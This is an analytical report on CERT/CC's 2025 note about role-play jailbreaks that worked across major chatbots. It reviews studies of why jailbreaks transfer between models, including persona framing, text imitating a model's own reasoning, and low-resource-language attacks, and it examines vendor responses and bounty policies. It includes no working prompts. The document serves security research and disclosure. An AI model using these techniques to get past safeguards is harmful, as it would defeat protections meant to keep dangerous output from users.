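In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used a computer search on small, freely available models to produce jailbreak text that also worked on commercial ones. It succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 per cent on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1 per cent on Claude. The text was often gibberish, so the result may not apply to jailbreaks in ordinary English. Still, it shows that one prompt can work on several companies' models at very different rates, a difference CERT/CC's lists would not reveal.

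### Does overlapping training data explain it?

An obvious explanation is that the companies trained their models on much of the same public text. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) reported an unusually direct test of this idea.

The researchers started with 75 small open models, which came from three training runs on each of 25 collections of text. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, the researchers then compared how often each prompt worked on one model with how often it worked on the other. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and a "reliable" jailbreak worked at least nine times in ten.

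| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same training text, in separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The prompts that worked on two models from separate training runs matched almost as closely when the models had learned from different collections of text as when they had learned from the same one. The training text did affect how often prompts worked on a model overall, accounting for roughly half the variation between models, with a wide margin of error.

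The bottom row matters most for the April note because it shows that more than half of the reliable jailbreaks carried over between models that shared neither a training run nor a collection of text. Chang and colleagues note that almost any model refuses the plainest harmful requests and fails against the strongest jailbreaks, so two models' results will overlap to some extent however they were trained. A strong enough jailbreak could therefore look "systemic" on nearly any list of chatbots.

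This evidence has several limitations. All the models had the same basic design, and in the main comparison they all had the same safety training, which could explain much of the agreement. Two collections could also share some text and differ mainly in how it was filtered. The largest models had one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than a leading commercial chatbot is likely to have. The automatic judge also missed many refusals. It put the average success rate at 53 per cent, which the researchers cut to 28 per cent after checking its work by hand, although the human labels still showed the same pattern on the four models they covered.

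The study also strengthens the complaint that CERT/CC gave no model versions. It compared 91 jailbreak templates, and when a model was trained anew on the same text, the template that had worked best remained the best in only 27 per cent of comparisons. A provider that trains a replacement model from scratch may therefore change which jailbreaks work without trying to block any.

### Similar models, and models that learn from each other

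A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before it produces an answer. Two models have similar representations if prompts that get similar lists in one model also get similar lists in the other. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether this similarity helps jailbreaks carry over from one model to another.

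The researchers tested 20 open models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and another model scored the answers for harmfulness and usefulness. To measure how similar the models were, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts so that refusal training would not affect the result.

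The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity can't be the only reason jailbreaks carry over. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which makes it somewhat more plausible that it holds for the large models behind commercial chatbots.

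A correlation like this might only reflect something else that similar models have in common. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more alike by training one company's model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, a process known as distillation. They did this for three pairs, and in the pair that changed most, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated, although the training data included none of that model's responses to harmful requests.

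This gives some support to Zou and colleagues' 2023 suggestion that their prompts might have worked so well on OpenAI's models because one of the open models the team used had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Commercial chatbots may resemble one another for the same reason. Chatbot answers are now common on the web, so a developer could train on a competitor's output unintentionally. But providers publish little about their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much such training contributed to the April results. It can hardly be the only cause, since the 2023 prompts also often worked on Google's PaLM 2.

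In the final version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the researchers also report that jailbreaks using a persona transferred between models far more often than those using a cipher. This is the most relevant result for Inception, which, according to CERT/CC, also involves playing a character. Every successful chatbot can follow a story but may not be able to read a given cipher.

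Research on other kinds of attack supports the same conclusion. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attacks that act directly on one language model's internal representations. These attacks succeeded on that model and failed on others. The later conference version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, uses the same idea to explain why jailbreaks hidden in images rarely work on other models. Each model converts images into its own internal form, whereas text reaches all models in much the same way. The jailbreaks CERT/CC reported may work across services partly because the services all accept English and companies have trained them all to do what a user asks in it.

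A model's behaviour also seems to be a better guide to how easily it can be jailbroken than its provider is. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied 82 models from 24 providers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found that models which gave similar answers, even to harmless prompts, tended to be about equally easy to jailbreak. After trying only five prompts on a new model, they could estimate its susceptibility better than by averaging the same provider's other models. A defence tuned on a model with similar behaviour also worked slightly better than one tuned on a model from the same provider. However, they measured how often jailbreaks succeeded overall, and two models can have the same success rate while being vulnerable to different prompts.

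Experiments by Angell and his co-authors show that similar representations help jailbreaks spread between models, but not what goes wrong inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds. That isn't enough to establish that the representations themselves are flawed, as they claim, and a model needs good representations of stories and instructions to be useful. They also tested single prompts on open models, without the back-and-forth that CERT/CC describes or the filters a provider may add.

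### Looking for a single cause

In April 2025, the month CERT/CC published its note, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still described the specific reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood". Some researchers have since looked for those reasons inside the models.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery recorded models' internal activity as they processed different types of jailbreak. They extracted a pattern of activity from one type and used it to make other, quite different types less effective. They conclude that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism". If so, Inception and Liddle's jailbreak could exploit the same weakness despite their different wording. But even if many jailbreaks exploit the same mechanism within one model, other companies' models don't necessarily share it.

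A chat service labels each piece of text as coming from the user, the provider, a web page or the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* makes the bolder claim that models identify the source mainly by how the text sounds, and that the label has little influence. MIT Technology Review covered the paper, whose co-authors include the independent researchers Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui, in its 2026 article *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*.

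*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* describes probes that measure which source a model attributes a passage to. The researchers used them on 313 attacks on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, in which a user's message included text imitating the model's own reasoning. On average, the probes scored this text at 79.1 per cent as the model's reasoning and 3.2 per cent as the user's text. The attack succeeded 60 per cent of the time against leading models. The paper describes attacks on several OpenAI models, and Cui and Ye told MIT Technology Review that they had since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

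This is the best candidate so far for a shared cause, because every company's chatbot needs some way to tell the user's words from the provider's. Whether it explains the April jailbreaks is less clear. In Inception the user openly asks for a story, and the jailbreak can work without the chatbot mistaking that request for anything else. Liddle's jailbreak seems to fit better if the user poses as another AI, but CERT/CC's description is too brief to tell whether the user does.

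On the present evidence, "systemic weakness" fairly describes a problem with how companies train chatbots to refuse, but the term would be misleading if it were used to mean one identified flaw.

### Why there is no component to patch

When many products share an ordinary software flaw, they often share a component. For example, about three weeks before the jailbreak note, CERT/CC listed vulnerabilities in "PyTorch Lightning 2.4.0 and earlier versions", a package that other developers build into their own software. The maintainers of such a package can fix the code once, and each company that uses it can install the new version and tell its customers. Because the title names the affected versions, a customer can check the version number instead of attempting an attack.

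CERT/CC did not name a component in the jailbreak note because it had not found one. Except for Copilot, each provider had trained its own model, so a change that OpenAI made to ChatGPT would not fix the problem in Claude or Gemini.

The file-name problem in Apple's file system is a closer parallel, because those vendors had also made similar mistakes in separate products. Each of them could find the faulty comparison in its code, but no AI provider can point to the line in a language model that makes it follow a fictional scenario too far. Removing the model's ability to follow fiction would also remove something customers want.

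Some security problems that involve a language model do have a component to repair. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* covers products that combine outside text with their own instructions so carelessly that a model can't tell them apart. One entry, from October 2026, concerns the software-development platform GitLab and lists 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2 as the first fixed versions of three release lines. DeepSeek drew a similar distinction when it called its example a traditional jailbreak.

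What providers can usefully share depends on what their chatbots have in common. If the same prompt works on several chatbots, one provider can send the text to the others. If the same technique works, providers need many variations of it to train against. A common repair is unlikely unless the chatbots are vulnerable for the same reason, and each company would probably still have to apply it to its own models.

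### Do these jailbreaks still work?

CERT/CC has not published a new test of either jailbreak, and none of the studies described above tried to repeat them, so it is uncertain whether fictional framing alone still defeats the leading chatbots. Anthropic's success in 2023 shows that a provider can train a model to refuse particular kinds of role play, though the training also makes the model less helpful with some harmless requests. Such a success is little evidence that the model will resist the next technique.

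Later results vary widely by method and model. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 were the most resistant models tested. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 4 per cent of plain harmful requests in English. One jailbreak raised that to 61 per cent and another to only 15 per cent, but the second reached 82 per cent in Bengali. A provider that tested the second jailbreak only in English would have greatly underestimated its model's vulnerability to it.

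Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, told MIT Technology Review that leading models "are much harder to prompt-inject now". He credited a combination of methods, from training to monitoring models in use, but doubted that it would be enough for highly sensitive purposes. His remark was about prompt injection, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Cui, an expert who tests models for a living, said that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, had still given her dangerous instructions. She also described getting past a model's guardrails by having it play a role, which is close to what CERT/CC reported, but the article doesn't say which model or when. Her examples show that failures are still possible, but not how common they are.

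Classifiers, separate filters that check a user's message or the chatbot's reply, could have done more than further training to stop these jailbreaks. A classifier that reads the reply can look for weapons instructions whatever story surrounds them, and it doesn't also have to be helpful to the user. Angell and colleagues favour such classifiers for this reason, and because a provider can update them without retraining the chatbot. Wei and colleagues warned, however, that a filter less capable than the model may miss a request that the model can interpret. A filter must also stop the answer. In CERT/CC's January tests, ChatGPT removed the user's prompt but still answered it.

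Classifiers should also make a single prompt less likely to work across companies, since it would have to get past each company's filter as well as its model. Outsiders can't easily measure how large this effect has been. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) points out that providers don't publish the details of their input filters, which makes it difficult to judge the model underneath. If a chatbot refuses Inception today, the company may have trained the weakness out of the model or only put a filter in front of it.

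## Which vendors were notified, which answered, and what status did each get?

CERT/CC's April vulnerability note lists seven vendors, and only DeepSeek has a published statement. Vendors can use their entries to tell customers what they have changed, but DeepSeek's statement doesn't report a change. For each of the other six, CERT/CC says it has "not received a statement from the vendor". Microsoft has no vendor entry, although its Copilot is on both lists of affected services.

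| Vendor | Notified (2025) | Days to publication | Published statement | Inception | Liddle's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | 27 March | Not Affected | Unknown |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
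| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| X (Twitter) | 8 April | 17 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft | No entry | – | – | – | – |

On the web page, CERT/CC labels the jailbreaks in these entries only "VU#667211.1" and "VU#667211.2". The CSAF version shows which is which, because it attaches DeepSeek's "not affected" status to the description of Inception.

No vendor has the status "Affected", although CERT/CC calls the services vulnerable in the title and names eight of them in the description. One vendor is listed as unaffected and six as undetermined.

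### The notification dates

CERT/CC notified five vendors on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, five days after the default 45 days ended for the first five vendors. The full 45 days would have lasted until 2 May for Meta and 23 May for X, so Meta had one week less than the default and X had four weeks less.

X had 17 days' notice before publication. If CERT/CC circulated its draft one to two weeks before publishing, as it typically does, X had only three to ten of those days to find the right people and examine the report before the draft arrived.

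CERT/CC doesn't explain the delays. It may have had trouble finding a contact, particularly for Grok, which it attributes to the social network "Twitter/X", while The Hacker News attributes it to the AI company xAI. A coordinator who contacted the social network first could have lost time.

The finders may also have tested some services later than others. Meta AI is the only service missing from the list for Liddle's jailbreak, which would make sense if somebody tested Meta AI late and only with Inception. This doesn't explain why X was notified last, though, since its chatbot, Grok, is on both lists.

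The notification dates are slightly ambiguous because CERT/CC says it sometimes uses the day a vendor first made contact, or the earliest day the vendor is known to have been aware of the flaw. X could have heard about the case from another company and asked to join, which VINCE allows. The five entries dated 6 March look more like a single round of messages from CERT/CC.

### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek answered on 27 March, three weeks after it was notified and 12 days before X was notified. It thanked CERT/CC for the report and made three points.

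DeepSeek told CERT/CC that its chatbot had hallucinated, or made up, the settings it appeared to reveal. It classified the example as a "traditional jailbreak attack", which it defined as getting past security restrictions "through specific contexts", and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". It promised to keep improving the model's protections.

The hallucination only partly supports the conclusion DeepSeek draws from it. If the details were invented, the jailbreak did not expose the real ones. But a model whose system prompt stays secret can still have a deep weakness in how it handles fiction. The argument works better if "architectural-level" means a breach of the system around the model, such as access to stored data or settings. DeepSeek would then be making a sound distinction between a chatbot that writes something it shouldn't and a service that exposes something real.

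Much of DeepSeek's reply answers a claim that CERT/CC didn't publish. CERT/CC doesn't allege a leak in the note, and it calls the weakness "systemic", not architectural. DeepSeek replied four weeks before publication, so it was probably responding to Kuszmar's report and not to a draft of the note. Kuszmar has since argued publicly that his discoveries go beyond ordinary filter bypasses, and he may have argued the same in his report. CERT/CC may also have planned to mention a leak and dropped the idea because DeepSeek's explanation was convincing, in which case the reply would have made the note more accurate.

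DeepSeek largely agrees with CERT/CC's published claim that Inception gets past a chatbot's guardrails, since DeepSeek's definition of a traditional jailbreak describes the same thing. DeepSeek doesn't mention whether it repeated the conversation itself, how often the jailbreak worked, or whether the chatbot went on to produce anything dangerous.

DeepSeek refers throughout to one example and one attack, which may be why it has a status for Inception but only the default status for Liddle's jailbreak. It may have received just one of the two reports in March, or it may have received both and nobody filled in the second part of the form. CERT/CC gives no date for either finder's report, so we can't tell which.

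### Does the reply support "Not Affected"?

Vendors normally claim this status for a simpler reason, such as not using the faulty component. In a case about a flaw involving a software library for the TPM, a security component in many computers, CERT/CC published a statement from the vendor SmileCDR that said, "We do not use the TPM library." DeepSeek instead accepts that somebody got past its restrictions but disputes how serious that was.

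The best argument for DeepSeek's status is that the label concerns vulnerabilities, and a company that doesn't consider a jailbreak a vulnerability could reasonably answer that its products don't have one. DeepSeek wouldn't be unusual in using its own definition, since AI vendors "diverge significantly" in whether and how they acknowledge AI-specific vulnerabilities, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025).

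But this argument would clear every vendor in the note, including those whose chatbots failed every time. It also conflicts with CERT/CC's definition of the status field, which indicates whether CERT/CC itself considers any of a vendor's products vulnerable or "in some way affected", so a vendor's own narrower definition doesn't determine the status.

Under CERT/CC's current advice, DeepSeek could have selected "Affected" and explained its position in the statement, or selected "Unknown" and linked to its own advisory. It might not have known this at the time, because an older version of CERT/CC's advice page doesn't define the three statuses, and the definitions may have been added after April 2025. DeepSeek may simply have chosen the status closest to "this is not the serious flaw you describe".

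CERT/CC's coordinators must also approve each status and statement a vendor submits through VINCE before publication, according to its instructions. If CERT/CC had strong evidence that Inception worked on DeepSeek, it should have rejected the status under its own rules. Otherwise, it should not have written without qualification that the jailbreak "affects" DeepSeek.

CERT/CC arguably had enough evidence to list DeepSeek as "Affected". It gives "vendor acknowledgement" as an example of sufficient evidence, and DeepSeek acknowledged a jailbreak in the statement that accompanies its "Not Affected" status.

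CERT/CC could have kept DeepSeek's choice and still warned readers about the conflict in an addendum, its own comment on a vendor's entry. It sometimes adds one, usually because it disagrees with the vendor or the vendor hasn't provided a statement. DeepSeek's entry has no addendum, and neither do the six without statements. The coordinators may have overlooked the contradiction, or seen it and preferred not to argue with the one company that had replied publicly.

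DeepSeek's entry is headed "DeepSeek Not Affected", although its status for Liddle's jailbreak, a few lines below, is "Unknown". Someone who read only the heading would conclude that DeepSeek was unaffected by both jailbreaks. The error is more prominent because CERT/CC lists "Affected" vendors first, then "Not Affected", then "Unknown", which puts DeepSeek at the top.

DeepSeek's "Not Affected" status also applies to the whole company, including the downloadable models that other businesses could run without its filters. Under CERT/CC's current advice, that status should be used only when the vendor is reasonably confident that no customer or downstream user could be affected. Nothing in DeepSeek's three points suggests that it considered those users.

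"Affected" was therefore the right status for DeepSeek and Inception under CERT/CC's definitions. The statement is more reliable than the label, and a customer would understand the situation better from the statement alone than from the label alone.

### Microsoft's missing entry

CERT/CC says the vendors listed in a note are companies it has notified because it is reasonably concerned that they may be affected. It also says both jailbreaks work on Copilot, so Microsoft should have had an entry even if CERT/CC failed to reach the company.

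The formatting error that puts Copilot under Claude could explain why Microsoft has no entry. Without Copilot, the list for Inception has seven main items, which match the seven vendors with entries. If the report or CERT/CC's working notes had the same layout, a coordinator going down the main items would have skipped Microsoft. That would have had to happen by early March, when the notices began to go out, and nobody would have noticed before publication.

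CERT/CC may instead have left Microsoft out because it treated OpenAI as the responsible vendor, since Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. That would be a poor reason, because Microsoft runs its own service and could have added its own filters whether or not OpenAI changed the underlying model. CERT/CC's procedure also includes warning downstream companies like Microsoft if the original vendor doesn't respond.

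A third possibility is that CERT/CC told Microsoft outside VINCE and didn't record it in the note. CERT/CC could probably have found a contact, because Microsoft has handled reports of software flaws for decades.

Copilot's customers have less information than the other vendors' customers. They can't see whether Microsoft ever heard about the jailbreaks through CERT/CC's process, while Google's customers can at least see that CERT/CC notified Google on 6 March.

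### The statements CERT/CC mentions but doesn't show

None of the vendor entries matches the claim in CERT/CC's "Solution" section that "various affected vendors" provided statements and altered their services. DeepSeek is listed as "Not Affected" by Inception and reports no change. The other six entries have no vendor statement.

The "Solution" section of the January note included a comment from an OpenAI spokesperson, although OpenAI's vendor entry recorded no statement. Several companies may also have responded in April without a statement appearing in their vendor entries, but CERT/CC quotes nobody in that note. Vendors can write in the shared case discussion or message the coordinators privately, and neither appears in the public note. A company might tell CERT/CC that it had adjusted a filter but not want to publish that, since doing so would invite people to test the new version.

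A less charitable explanation is that the sentence was loosely written. An author adapting the January "Solution" section could have turned one company's mitigation into a claim about several. The singular "To prevent the jailbreak" would fit this explanation, since the April note covers two jailbreaks.

CERT/CC's claim that companies changed their services seems more likely to have come from private messages. The claim is specific, and CERT/CC would have had little reason to include it if no company had told it so. But "various" could mean two vendors or six, and CERT/CC doesn't describe any attempt to check the changes.

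In VINCE, a vendor can also submit "Unknown" and leave the statement blank, because it selects a status and writes a statement in separate steps. Its entry in the published note would look the same as that of a company that never opened the case, so the six identical entries may reflect quite different behaviour.

### No CVE identifier and no score

CERT/CC stopped publishing CVSS scores in 2020, which explains the missing severity score. The lack of a CVE identifier is harder to explain.

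CERT/CC says in *For Reporters*, its advice page for finders, that it intends "all eligible vulnerabilities" it coordinates to receive an identifier. It assigns one itself when no vendor can or will, or when a case involves several vendors and it is unclear who should. A disagreement among the seven vendors would therefore not have prevented CERT/CC from assigning identifiers.

The most likely explanation is that CERT/CC did not consider the jailbreaks eligible, although the page doesn't define that word. If so, CERT/CC was willing to warn the public about the jailbreaks as vulnerabilities but not to catalogue them that way, so its position was closer to DeepSeek's than the note's title suggests.

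CERT/CC would also have had to decide whether Inception was one flaw or as many as eight, since each provider had to change its own service. A single identifier would have implied a shared fault that nobody had located, while eight would have implied separate faults, contrary to CERT/CC's main point that the jailbreaks were not separate. It may have left the identifier field empty to avoid choosing.

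Many companies use CVE identifiers to match public warnings to their own software lists and to other databases. If a note has no CVE identifier, a security team has to search for it by its VU# number or name.

### What a security tool would read

A CSAF file lists products and vulnerabilities and connects them by status. If a vendor has marked a product as affected, software can compare the file with a company's inventory and raise an alert.

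The April file lists only one product, DeepSeek's, which CERT/CC marks as "known not affected" by Inception. The file doesn't link Liddle's jailbreak to any product, so it omits DeepSeek's "Unknown" status for that jailbreak. The six other vendors are named only in the file's text, where CERT/CC repeats the full description from the web page.

According to *CSAF*, a page in the documentation for the vulnerability management tool DefectDojo, the tool creates a separate finding for each pairing of a vulnerability with an asset and imports assets marked "known not affected" as inactive. The April file has one such pairing, between Inception and DeepSeek. By those rules, a company that imported the file into DefectDojo would get a single inactive finding and nothing about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

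The CSAF file also gives both jailbreaks the same identifier, VU#667211, while CERT/CC distinguishes them on the web page with ".1" and ".2". Software that uses the identifier to avoid duplicates could merge the two.

CERT/CC's limit of two statuses also applies to ordinary software flaws, including the TPM case, but the effect is more severe here. When several vendors are marked "Affected", software still has useful entries to match after vendors with unknown status are left out. In the April case, the only vendor left was the one with the most doubtful status.

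The CSAF format allows more than two statuses. *Would CSAF be appropriate for SBOM VEX?*, a contributor's post to a mailing list hosted by OASIS, the standards body that maintains CSAF, mentions "under investigation" as well as the two that CERT/CC supports. CERT/CC could have used this status to include the six vendors in the product list. It would have been an imperfect substitute for "Unknown", because it implies that somebody is investigating, and CERT/CC may not have known whether anybody was.

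The same contributor defines "known not affected" as a claim about a particular version of a product, but DeepSeek's entry lists no version. Even if the status had been correct on 27 March, a company reading the file a year later could not tell whether it still applied to the model it was using.

### How news sites reported the vendors

The Hacker News' *New Reports Uncover Jailbreaks, Unsafe Code, and Data Theft Risks* (2025), dated 29 April, lists seven services that the jailbreaks could defeat but omits DeepSeek. The list includes Copilot, so the author evidently used CERT/CC's description of the services, not just the vendor entries. The author may have left out DeepSeek because its status was "Not Affected". That would be a reasonable reading of the label, but it would exclude the only company that had publicly accepted that the example was a jailbreak. The omission could also have been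 accidental, since the article introduces its list with "like" and doesn't claim to be complete.

An earlier version of CERT/CC's list is unlikely to explain the difference. CyberMaterial's *AI Vulnerabilities Found in Major Platforms* (2025), published a day before The Hacker News article, already counts eight services for Inception and seven for Liddle's jailbreak, the same totals as in the current note.

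CyberMaterial makes different mistakes. It describes Meta AI as the only service "not affected" by Liddle's jailbreak, but CERT/CC only leaves Meta AI off its list of affected services and gives Meta the status "Unknown". It also reports that affected vendors "acknowledged the vulnerabilities", but CERT/CC says that vendors provided statements, and DeepSeek's was partly a denial. CyberMaterial calls the jailbreaks "critical" in its opening sentence and low in severity two paragraphs later.

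Cyber Security News' *New Inception Jailbreak Attack Bypasses ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, & Copilot* gives the fullest account of the vendors. It includes DeepSeek and summarises the company's reply fairly, but doesn't mention its "Not Affected" status. It also says that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Mistral AI and X had not issued public statements. CERT/CC's note lists the same six vendors without statements, so the site may have taken the list from there without contacting any of them. This part of the article doesn't mention Microsoft, although the headline names Copilot.

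The article also says that internal investigations and updates at these companies are "reportedly underway", but it doesn't identify who reported this, so the claim is weak evidence. None of the three articles quotes a spokesperson or links to a company's own announcement. DeepSeek's statement is the only vendor account they add to the one CERT/CC gave.

### Changes since publication

Vendors can edit their status or statement in VINCE at any time, and the edit appears in the published note as soon as CERT/CC approves it. OpenAI or Google could still add a sentence about what it changed in 2025, and DeepSeek could correct its status.

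None of the seven vendor entries shows an update after 25 April 2025, the day the note was published. CERT/CC revised the note on 29 April, so that revision probably changed the main text. CERT/CC doesn't describe the change, and the CSAF file's history gives only the date. The note has remained at revision 3.

CERT/CC does sometimes return to old notes, as it did with the CSAF version of the January note eighteen months after publication.

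## Where could a finder report a jailbreak to each provider?

In spring 2025 a finder could report a jailbreak to OpenAI through a feedback form and to Anthropic by email. Neither company accepted jailbreaks through its security channel, where a notice from an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC would normally arrive. Both companies now offer large rewards for a narrow kind of jailbreak, but it isn't known whether either of the April jailbreaks would qualify.

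OpenAI's bounty rules on Bugcrowd and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) both separate jailbreaks from security flaws, because different staff can fix them. A security team deals with flaws that let an outsider reach a company's systems or data, and engineers can usually correct the code responsible. A jailbreak exploits the model's behaviour, which other staff shape through training, filters and usage rules. OpenAI's wording on jailbreaks was the same in July 2024 and November 2025, so it almost certainly applied in April 2025. Anthropic dated its policy 14 February 2025 and had not changed it by June 2026. Its security form is on HackerOne, which, like Bugcrowd, runs bounties for other companies.

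| | OpenAI, spring 2025 | OpenAI, later | Anthropic, spring 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security contact | Bugcrowd or email | Bugcrowd | HackerOne form | HackerOne form |
| Jailbreaks in scope there? | No | No | No | No |
| Route for an ordinary jailbreak | Feedback form | Feedback form (November 2025) | Email | Email |
| Top reward for a "universal" jailbreak | First offered in July 2025 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
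| Promised reply to security reports | "Prompt" | Aim of 3 business days | 3 business days | 3 business days |
| Legal protection for jailbreak research | Yes | Yes (November 2025) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Limits on publication | Wait for permission, with a 90-day aim | Same (November 2025); non-disclosure agreement in the paid programme | Agree the timing | Agree the timing; non-disclosure agreement in the paid programme |

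The table omits DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral AI, but this is not evidence that they lacked a reporting channel. The survey of vendors' policies discussed below includes Google, Microsoft and Meta.

### A bounty that excludes jailbreaks

In November 2025, OpenAI's bug bounty paid $200 to $6,500 for most security flaws, with a maximum of $20,000. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, describes a steep increase a year later.

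Under OpenAI's 2025 Bugcrowd rules, jailbreaks earned no reward, even if the chatbot wrote malicious code or explained how to do something harmful. They came first in a list of excluded "safety issues", below a warning in capitals to stop and not skim, which suggests that many people had been sending them to Bugcrowd anyway. The rules made an exception for jailbreaks with an "additional directly verifiable security impact", which would presumably include one that exposed another customer's data. The April jailbreaks, as CERT/CC described them, had no such impact.

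OpenAI's reason is that safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. That describes most jailbreaks fairly, and it is a good reason not to pay for each one. It is a weaker reason to keep reports of them from the security team, because a company can benefit from learning about a problem before it knows how to fix it.

OpenAI asks finders to report jailbreaks through its model-behaviour feedback form so that its researchers can improve the model. If Kuszmar had accepted his referral to Bugcrowd, the rules there would have directed him to this form. OpenAI promises a prompt first response to bounty submissions but gives no response time for reports made through the form.

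OpenAI's "safe harbor", a promise of legal protection for good-faith research, covers work on model issues if the finder follows its policy. That policy requires finders to keep a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises publication, which the team aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. CERT/CC publishes after 45 days by default, so a jailbreak reported there could become public before OpenAI had authorised publication, and the finder might wonder whether the safe harbor still applied. It isn't clear whether the confidentiality rule covers jailbreaks, since the 90 days start with a report to a programme that doesn't accept them.

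In its policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and refers finders to "dedicated channels" for safety issues. If the policy was already in force in April 2025, OpenAI would not have assigned an identifier to either jailbreak, although CERT/CC still could have.

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that could cause harm but aren't conventional security flaws. The programme accepts, for example, prompt injections that take over a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026), but it still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The original objection still applies to jailbreaks, because the finder would have to identify a specific fix for a problem that OpenAI says has no such fix.

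### How common is the exclusion?

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists, then searched websites and bounty platforms for each one's rules. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36 per cent). Another 40 per cent ran a bounty, and the rest took reports without offering a reward. Only 48 vendors (18 per cent) mentioned problems specific to AI.

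Companies that build models did better than the rest. About half of them mentioned AI flaws, and only 8 per cent had no reporting channel.

Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks; three accepted reports of them and eight did not. Ten policies accepted reports of prompt injection and four excluded them. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Vendors were evidently more willing to take a report when the flaw could harm someone other than the user. The jailbreak figures come from a small group, though, as most vendors hadn't stated a position.

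Google said it rejected jailbreaks because each one affects only the "user's own session" and preventing them all "may be completely infeasible". Meta excluded some AI problems because they "cannot consistently be reproduced". For AI flaws of all kinds, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven described the behaviour as expected, and five cited poor reproducibility.

Piao and colleagues classify Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic as "active supporters", a group of nine vendors that encourage AI reports and explain in some detail what they want. Even so, Google rejects jailbreaks from its main programme. It has a separate programme for risks of abuse, but it is unclear from the study whether a jailbreak would qualify. Microsoft publishes a severity table for common AI flaws and had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor, but its position on jailbreaks is also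 unclear from the study. OpenAI is one of eight "back channel" vendors, which exclude AI problems from their formal programmes but accept reports of them elsewhere, without a reward.

The history that Piao and colleagues compiled runs to August 2025, so it covers the period of the April note well, but it includes only what vendors published. Ten companies had private bounties with rules that only invited researchers could see, and a company whose policy doesn't mention AI might still accept a jailbreak report. A written policy also doesn't show whether anybody reads the reports.

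Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41 per cent of the incidents involving these vendors, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. News coverage influences which incidents enter the database, so the 41 per cent figure probably overstates how common these problems are compared with security failures that get less coverage. The researchers recommend that vendors at least track these problems through a dedicated reporting channel, but don't conclude that bounties should cover them.

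Many AI products, including Copilot, run on a model from a different company, so a finder may not know which company can fix the problem. Piao and colleagues also recommend that the product's vendor either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose which model it uses, so that finders can report to the developer directly. A finder who had jailbroken Copilot in 2025 could reasonably have written to Microsoft, OpenAI or both.

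### Paying for "universal" jailbreaks

Like OpenAI's, Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, but Anthropic pays for some of them through a separate programme, which it began expanding in August 2024. The expanded programme offered up to $15,000 for new "universal" jailbreaks in especially dangerous areas, such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had already been paying invited outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly overstated the case when it reported that no technology company then had a formal process for doing this.

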